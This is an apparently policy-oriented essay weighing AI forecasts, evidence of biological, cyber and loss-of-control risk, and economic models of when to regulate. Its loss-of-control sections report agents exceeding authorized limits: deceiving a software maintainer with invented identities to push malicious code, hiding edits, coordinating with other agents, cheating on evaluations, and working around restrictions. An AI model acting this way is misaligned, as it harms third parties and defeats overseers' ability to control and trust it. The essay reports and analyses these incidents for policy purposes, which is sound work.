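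The survey included a question on persuasion, but nobody could score it because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework before the year ended. A law that relied on forecasts of company ratings would have the same weakness, since a company can stop rating a risk.

These forecasters were unusual. Most came from the AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Yet those who expected such machines before 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them later. In the tournament, which covered a longer period, participants' accuracy on near-term questions also had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore little help in deciding whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe.

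*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-authored, describes a project that asks 339 experts new questions every month. One question was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to a news summary by Bazir, the median expert put the chance at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

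On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems on the list. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another problem on the list, on the Navier-Stokes equations. One success four years before the forecast's deadline does not show that 20% was a bad forecast, because about one in five events given that probability should happen, though the early date is notable.

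The panel also underestimated progress over a much shorter period. In April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast was that the best model's 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecast rise, over just more than eight months, implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's estimate in March 2025. In January 2026, however, METR had published a figure of 4.3 months for the years since 2023.

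Experts' dates for human-level AI have moved far more than their benchmark forecasts. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. When the survey asked about the full automation of labor instead, the median was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that language models drafted and RAND staff checked, notes that the wording of the question alone can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. Nobody can check these dates yet, but they depend too much on wording to be a good basis for a statutory deadline.

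### Grading a scenario

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, which many readers missed.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. In the scenario, the best model scored 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the real figure was 74.5%. The estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was also too high. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas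 the real race was much closer.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published every prediction and its result. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. In July 2026, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the review, raised their estimate to about 75%.

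Another well-known forecast has a more mixed record. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, four as still undecided and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. A legislator who believed that prediction might have concluded that regulating a few large companies would be enough.

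### Which way the errors ran

Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do were too low, including those from the 2022 tournament, METR's main trend line, the expert panel's time horizons, and the hacking and weapons questions in the AI Digest survey. Forecasts of how society would respond were more often too high. The AI Digest's participants expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. Revenue was an exception, growing almost twice as fast as they expected.

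*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than actually happened, at least for 2025, whereas the experts predicted slower progress. Lawmakers therefore can't correct for forecasting errors by assuming that everything will come sooner than forecasters expect.

Famous mistakes are a misleading sample of AI forecasts, because people remember misses such as the Olympiad gold and forget accurate forecasts such as the FrontierMath one, which was off by less than one percentage point. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded all 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The record is honest, but a hit rate without probabilities is weak evidence of skill, because it depends on how hard the predictions were. A forecaster who gets half of their bold predictions right may be very good, even though anyone could score 100% with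 easy predictions, such as that computers will get faster.

### A revision of years in three months

The group behind *AI 2027* has revised its dates repeatedly. The milestones in the table differ somewhat, but the changes of direction are clear:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for human-level AI, with later medians |
| February 2026 | Median for full automation of coding is 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
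| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Everyone in the group thinks a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better methods had made them "somewhat more confident". *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), made the largest revision of all less than three months later. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to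 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the recent doubling in the company's pace. From this they calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. The figure matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The new estimate put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had looked too fast nine months earlier.

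Other calculations supported the change. Extrapolating either the recent rate of progress or the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave a date in the second half of 2027. A projection from employees' estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, but it was later if they also required a smaller effect in May.

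These methods agree, but they are less independent than they seem because several use data from Anthropic. METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, so the same 80% share would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have been much less surprising. According to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. If Anthropic sped up mainly because it adopted a new training method, as nostalgebraist suggested, part of the revision would have to be reversed.

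*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that others revised their views after the same study. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many skeptics. In May, the expert panel's median date for human-level AI was still 2050, decades later than the AI Futures Project's. The panel's definition requires most of its members to agree that such AI exists, which would delay the date somewhat, but not by 20 years.

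### What this means for a law that takes years

SB 53 became law a year after the veto, and its first summary of incidents is due in January 2027. During that time, the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later and then much earlier. The median forecast from its filtered model is that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in February 2027, about a month after California's first summary is due.

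If a law takes two years from first draft to first effect, time horizons would grow about elevenfold in that period if they doubled every seven months, and about a hundredfold if they doubled every 3.6 months. Someone drafting a law in March 2025 could have chosen either rate in good faith, since METR's paper reported both a seven-month trend and a faster one.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues deal with this uncertainty in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* by describing several paths to 2030 instead of predicting one. Progress could slow or plateau, for instance because developers run short of data or electricity. It could continue at its recent rate. Or it could accelerate dramatically, most plausibly because AI begins to speed up AI research. The table applies these paths to a model that has a 40-hour horizon today:

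| Path | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|
| Plateau | About 40 hours |
| Slowdown to a seven-month doubling time | About 430 hours, or two and a half working months |
| Recent rate (3.6 months) | About 4,000 hours, or two working years |
| Acceleration | Longer than anyone could time a person doing |

These figures are only arithmetic, but they show how wide a range a law may have to cover two years after it passes. They also help with practical choices, such as how early a trigger rule should give warning. If danger begins at a 160-hour horizon and safeguards take a year to build, the warning should come at 49 hours with a seven-month doubling time, and at 16 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time.

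A range of forecasts, unlike a single forecast, lets a lawmaker compare the mistakes that could follow from choosing each of those numbers. If the alarm is set at 16 hours and progress turns out to be slow, developers will have safeguards ready about 11 months earlier than necessary. If it is set at 49 hours and progress is fast, a dangerous model will exist for about six months before the safeguards do. The choice then depends on how bad each month of being early or late would be, which is easier to debate than the year in which AI will surpass human researchers. For a cheap safeguard, 16 hours is clearly the better setting.

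Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts in this way, as military planners use contingencies. Planners don't need to agree on the probability of a war over Taiwan before preparing for one. The RAND team also wants governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. One of its examples is an AI that can, without help, complete software projects lasting several weeks. The best models are only one or two doublings away from that, so at METR's latest rate, governments that adopted this trigger in April 2026 might have to act on it within a year. The team also warns that annual assessments, which SB 53 provides for, would be too slow if progress is fast.

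### Two readings of the same record

Someone who wants evidence before rules can take this record as a warning against writing laws around forecasts. A well-informed group moved its dates by a year or more within three months, mainly because of one study whose evidence is mostly not public. A statute based on *AI 2027* would have looked too strict in early 2026, one based on the group's August forecast would have looked too lax by November, and legislatures can't amend statutes every quarter. Even the milestone forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor accept have been uneven so far, and least accurate on some of the most important dangers.

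Forecasts this unstable can also be read as a reason to write rules that don't depend on any one of them. A duty to report incidents is useful however AI progresses through 2030. A trigger rule stays dormant if progress stops and applies early if progress speeds up. Waiting also depends on a forecast that nothing dangerous will arrive before the legislature is ready to act, and that forecast is no more reliable than the others.

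The second reading is more convincing for reporting duties and for cheap safeguards with a trigger than for a ban that starts on a fixed date or a license based on a fixed number, because those last two rely on a forecast and may be badly wrong in either direction. A trigger rule also depends partly on forecasts, as the choice between 16 and 49 hours shows. But an error in that choice leads to some months of unnecessary or missing safeguards, whereas an error in the date of a ban could make it start years too early or too late.

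### A record that would settle the matter

Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated its methods are. A useful record would consist of forecasts, published one and two years ahead with ranges, of the abilities that worry lawmakers, such as hacking and help with weapons. Testers outside the companies would decide the results, using the same tests throughout. Forecasters would have to beat a simple extension of the trend, which individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to do, and their 80% ranges would have to contain the result about 80% of the time.

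About 35 independent forecasts would give a good chance of distinguishing someone whose 80% ranges are right 80% of the time from someone whose ranges are right only 60% of the time. The forecasts would need to cover several years and several kinds of ability, because one surprising model in a given year could make most forecasts about that year's models wrong. If forecasters passed that test two years ahead, legislatures could reasonably write dates and numbers into law. If they passed it only one year ahead, it would be better to leave the numbers to an agency that can update them every few months. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030.

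## What evidence of danger has appeared since 2024

Opponents of SB 1047 also complained that lawmakers had little evidence about existing models. On the day of the veto, Lofgren again asked for rules based on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Much more data exists now, but it is easy to misread because different kinds measure different things. Testing a model on its own shows its capability. An uplift study, which compares people with and without AI help on a task relevant to causing harm, shows how much difference the model makes. Only attacks and accidents show actual harm. A model may do well on a biology exam but be little use to a beginner who lacks laboratory skills, and a model that could help a terrorist may never be used by one.

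### Biological weapons

Lofgren's complaint was fair in 2024. That January, OpenAI published an experiment in which 100 biologists and biology students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Half had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

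By June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues thought the evidence had grown, even since their March draft. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a written test. In February, OpenAI had reported a medium risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had just adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which had helped users get biological knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

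These findings are about capability, and most came from the developers. Bommasani and colleagues therefore put biological attacks among the risks with "unclear but growing" evidence, along with hacking and loss of control. They counted scams, fake sexual images and biased output as established harms.

Uplift studies come closer to measuring what a legislator needs to know. In May 2025, Anthropic reported one in which small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4, without its usual safeguards, scored 63%. Someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a weapon.

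Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, so the beginners were not getting all the help the models could give. Nine in ten beginners said that safeguards gave them little trouble.

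The results were very different in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI models or with only the internet. The beginners attempted harmless tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

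| Study | Task | Without AI | With AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Written plan | 25% average score | 63% average score | 2.5 times the score |
| Zhang and colleagues | Problems at a computer | | | 4.2 times the accuracy (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9) |
| Hong, Kleinman and colleagues | Laboratory work | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished | None detected |

The laboratory result is less reassuring than it looks because so few participants succeeded. A rough 95% interval puts the AI group's success rate between about a fifth of the other group's rate and almost three times that rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success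 rate by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Together, the studies suggest that 2025 models helped beginners much more with knowledge than with practical skill, which fits the common view that laboratory work depends on tricks people learn by doing. But a trial with mid-2025 models can't show how much late-2026 models would help. Because laboratory trials take months to run, a legislature that waits for one will always be looking at results for an old model.

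A company can also fail to notice for most of a year that part of a safeguard isn't working. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the AI filters that block requests for help with weapons. The company now rates the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons as higher than it did at the time. The gap apparently did no harm, since no AI-assisted biological attack has become public.

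### Cyberattacks

Hacking is easier to study because testers can let a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a significant improvement on these multi-step attacks when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulations. By May, the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months, faster than the eight-month doubling AISI had reported in late 2025.

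These simulations may overstate what a model could do to a real company. The networks had no active defenders or defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI also found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores if nobody notices. But Mythos Preview was still improving when the testers reached their limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might have achieved more.

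Dangerous abilities are also spreading faster. In July 2026, AISI reported that leading openly available models could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A safeguard that only the leading companies apply therefore protects people for less time than it used to.

The test results don't show uplift, because skilled hackers could already do much of what the models did, but real attacks give some idea of it. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, mostly with ordinary hacking tools. Claude's output also overstated its success, for example by listing passwords that didn't work.

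If the hackers' time had been the only limit, handing Claude 80% to 90% of the work would have let the same team attack five to ten times as many targets. The actual increase was probably smaller because people had to check Claude's results. Measuring it exactly would require knowing how the same team would have done without Claude.

AI seems to have added much less to the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigators had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The loss was more than twelve times SB 1047's $500 million threshold, but the bill covered only harms that a model had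 caused or materially enabled.

The evidence on hacking has nevertheless changed the views of two of the best-known skeptics. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they underestimated how quickly models could improve at cybersecurity. They had objected to policies based on speculative risks, but they now think the evidence that widespread AI attacks could soon be possible is enough to justify urgent action.

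### Loss of control

In June 2025, nearly all the evidence that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes came from laboratories. Bommasani and colleagues cited models that behaved well in training but pursued other goals afterwards, and models that exploited loopholes to earn rewards. They called the effects benign so far but thought they might foreshadow harm. A year later, AI agents were attacking real organizations, most famously Hugging Face.

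The UK government had an incident of its own in late July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given them internet access, so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took actions against real people or organizations that nobody had authorized:

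| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Another agent left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used them.

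A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. But it wrote that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and AISI's security team noticed the problem because an agent was sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

Mythos 5's rate of 9 runs in 43, about 21%, is weak evidence about ordinary use. The public can't use the model in this configuration, and the runs were not independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe it couldn't finish the task without going beyond its limits. That mistake doesn't account for all of the behavior, because other agents did the same when they had everything they needed.

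### Did the agents know the people were real?

An agent's behavior would be less alarming if it believed that everyone it met was part of a simulation. The records are mixed on whether Mythos 5 believed this. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent reasoned that the software platform was probably "genuinely real" but treated the developers on it as part of the test.

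In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. In the same investigation, AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

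A model's written belief that it is being tested is therefore a weak reason to discount its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that the situation isn't real. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss almost any alarming result, since models increasingly recognize tests.

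Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Its newer models attacked less often in the replays, but they also more often said that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the improvement. If greater awareness explains it, the newer models may behave no better outside a test. But in September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

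### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic had found similar behavior in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems. In each, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. A much larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

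Anthropic blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the faults as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had noticed both faults before the incidents.

On October 9, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

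In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so the case gives some support to Newsom's complaint that size is a poor proxy for danger, although a false tip is a very minor harm by SB 1047's standards.

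Security specialists and AI safety researchers mostly accept these facts but draw different lessons. Many in security blame companies that skipped basic precautions, while many safety researchers think models' aims will get harder to control as the models become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan lean towards the security view and argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. They also point out that the agents were bad at hiding their tracks, so the public learned about the problem while the damage was still small. But they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release.

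Both explanations can be true, because an agent needs both a reason and a means to attack. Removing the means through better security is quicker than removing the reason, but future models may be better at getting around that security. The incidents happened during testing and internal use, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have missed all of them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

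Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is unlikely for several reasons. The company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. The misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and it is very unlikely to have missed misalignment that was both severe and pervasive. If it had, its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company still raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

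Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the misalignment risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

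The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement, because if models are safe only for lack of the capability to do much harm, the reassurance weakens as they become more capable. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would have more than doubled between mid-July and early December. A finding of low risk in July is therefore weak evidence about December's models and even weaker evidence about the models a law might cover in 2028.

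METR has found similar problems in Anthropic's assessment of how far AI could automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the models of mid-July posed low risk. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since the February report. A rule that takes effect at a threshold works badly if the company and an informed outsider can't agree on whether the threshold has been crossed.

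Other companies' models might be better or worse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, but METR ran it before the summer's incidents. A larger obstacle is that nobody has settled how to measure this kind of risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

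### Which standard of evidence each risk meets

Newsom's message mixed demands for proof of past harm, for a measured trend in dangerous capability, and for safeguards that work. The three risks do very differently on them:

| Risk | Past harm | Trend in dangerous capability | Safeguards that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No known AI-assisted attack | Strong on written tests, unclear in the laboratory | Classifiers, with a long gap at one company |
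| Cyberattacks | Real break-ins, with AI's share often unclear | Strong, and getting faster | Filters that determined attackers can beat |
| Loss of control | Break-ins and near misses, with no catastrophe | No agreed measure | Limits on internet access work; training is unproven |

A legislator who wants evidence of past harm can still say about biological weapons what Lofgren said in 2024. A legislator who wants evidence of a trend has to decide what to measure. Models' knowledge of biology has clearly passed a worrying level, but the only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners from using them. A legislator who thinks the main obstacle to making a weapon is knowledge should therefore be much more worried than one who thinks the main obstacle is practical skill.

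Of the three risks, hacking best meets the demand for evidence of a trend, because government testers have measured it repeatedly and the direction is clear. It also meets the demand for evidence of past harm if break-ins and theft count, but not if the harm must be as large as those in SB 1047 and one that would not have happened without AI. Safeguards are weak, as AISI showed in February 2026 when it introduced an automated method that gets around the defenses of even the best-protected AI systems. No such method is needed for openly available models.

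Evidence of a trend is weakest for loss of control, because researchers can count incidents but have no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to defy its developer. Yet this risk may have the strongest case for an immediate rule if the test is whether a safeguard works. Restricting what an agent can reach on the internet is an old and well-understood precaution. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and the July incident happened in the one that lacked them. A legislature could require such controls during testing without first deciding whether the agents that attacked strangers were misaligned, confused or merely persistent.

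## The costs of waiting and of acting too early

Lawmakers who find this evidence too thin can wait for more, but whether they should depends on what might happen in the meantime and on how the drawbacks of regulating now compare with those of regulating later.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a legislature can pass a rule now or wait until research has established whether frontier models are dangerous. Five quantities matter:

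- *p*, the probability that the models are dangerous;
- *q*, the probability that harm strikes during the wait if they are;
- *H*, the size of the harm;
- *C*, the cost of a rule now;
- *K*, the cost of a rule later, which the legislature passes only if research confirms the danger.

The expected costs are then:

waiting = *pqH* + *pK*

acting now = *C*

For illustration, let *p* be 10%, *H* 1,000 units, *C* 10 and *K* 8. This assumes that a later rule costs slightly less because lawmakers can aim it better. If *q* is 5%, waiting costs 5 + 0.8 = 5.8 units, so the legislature should wait. If *q* is 20%, waiting costs 20.8 units, about twice as much as acting. The two choices cost the same when *q* is about 9.2%.

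The answer changes even though the probability that the models are dangerous is 10% in both cases, so people who argue only about whether AI is dangerous are leaving out part of the question. *q* also depends on the length of the wait, so waiting six months for more research is a very different policy from waiting five years.

The model assumes that research costs nothing, that its results are always right, and that the rule prevents all the harm. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time. A lower break-even point means acting now is worthwhile at a smaller risk.

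| Change to the model | Break-even *q* | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | |
| Research costs 2 units | 7.2% | Acting now |
| Research misses a tenth of dangers and raises false alarms about a tenth of safe systems | 3.7% | Acting now |
| The rule prevents only half of the harm | 18.4% | Waiting |

Errors in the research matter so much because a legislature that waits has to rely on the result. (The calculation assumes a missed danger has a 50% chance of causing the full harm later.) If the wait produces no evidence, the legislature faces the same choice again after running the risk for nothing. People who want to wait should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and from whom.

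Doubts about whether the rule works, by contrast, favor waiting. A safeguard that does nothing isn't worth its cost, however great the danger. A reporting duty is a partial exception, because its value lies in making the research faster or more accurate.

### Option value

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, at first mostly with wilderness as the example. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible developments with uncertain effects. They found that keeping a choice open has a value of its own if people will learn more before they have to decide. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

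Suppose a government can build a dam now, flooding a valley, or wait ten years to decide. Building now brings 3 units of benefit over the first decade. After that, the dam is equally likely to be worth 10 units or minus 10, depending on how much people come to value the valley. A planner who ignores the chance to learn expects 3 units from building now and nothing from building later, and so builds now. A planner who expects to know the answer in ten years can wait, build only if the dam is worth 10, and expect 5 units. Waiting is therefore better even for a planner who is not averse to risk.

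In this example, option value favors waiting because building is the step nobody can undo. With AI, both the harm from a model and the effects of a rule may be hard to undo. Nobody can bring back the victims of an attack, or recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. That gives lawmakers a reason to hold a model back until they know more. But the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when companies have to buy equipment with only one use. A startup that closes because of a rule won't reopen when the legislature repeals the rule. People can also die because of a delay, if the model would have helped doctors treat them.

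Whether to wait or act early depends on how quickly we learn about the danger compared with how quickly it develops. In a climate exercise, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may arrive soon. Biological weapons look more like the second case, because laboratory trials are slower than the release of new AI models.

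Option value also depends on the rule, supporting a short hold on publishing a model's weights but counting against a permanent ban on openly available models. A three-month hold preserves the choice to publish the weights later, whereas publication can't be undone. A permanent ban would also close off options, because the companies and researchers who rely on open models would move on to something else.

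### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. Early on, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The weak security of the early internet is a good example.

In the model's terms, Collingridge's point is that *K* may be much larger than *C*. If a later rule cost 50 units instead of 8, the break-even value of *q* would fall from 9.2% to 5%. At 100 units, acting now would be at least as good as waiting even if there were no chance of harm during the wait, because waiting would carry a 10% chance of a cost ten times as high.

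How fast *K* grows depends on how companies distribute their models and how much others rely on them. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter for every user overnight, but if it has published the weights, it can't add one to the copies that others hold. Businesses that have reorganized around a model will also resist losing it. The dilemma is therefore sharper for openly available models and for uses that companies and governments depend on than for a new service from a single developer.

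Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake, and this applies to laws as much as to technologies.

### When slower adoption pays

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

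A planner should adopt the new technology in a sector when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. The sectors with the least potential for damage should go first. In the example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. Half of the adopting sectors would be stuck with the technology, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. On the best path, full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher.

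Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for adopting a better technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of it. The result holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces; for smaller harms, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

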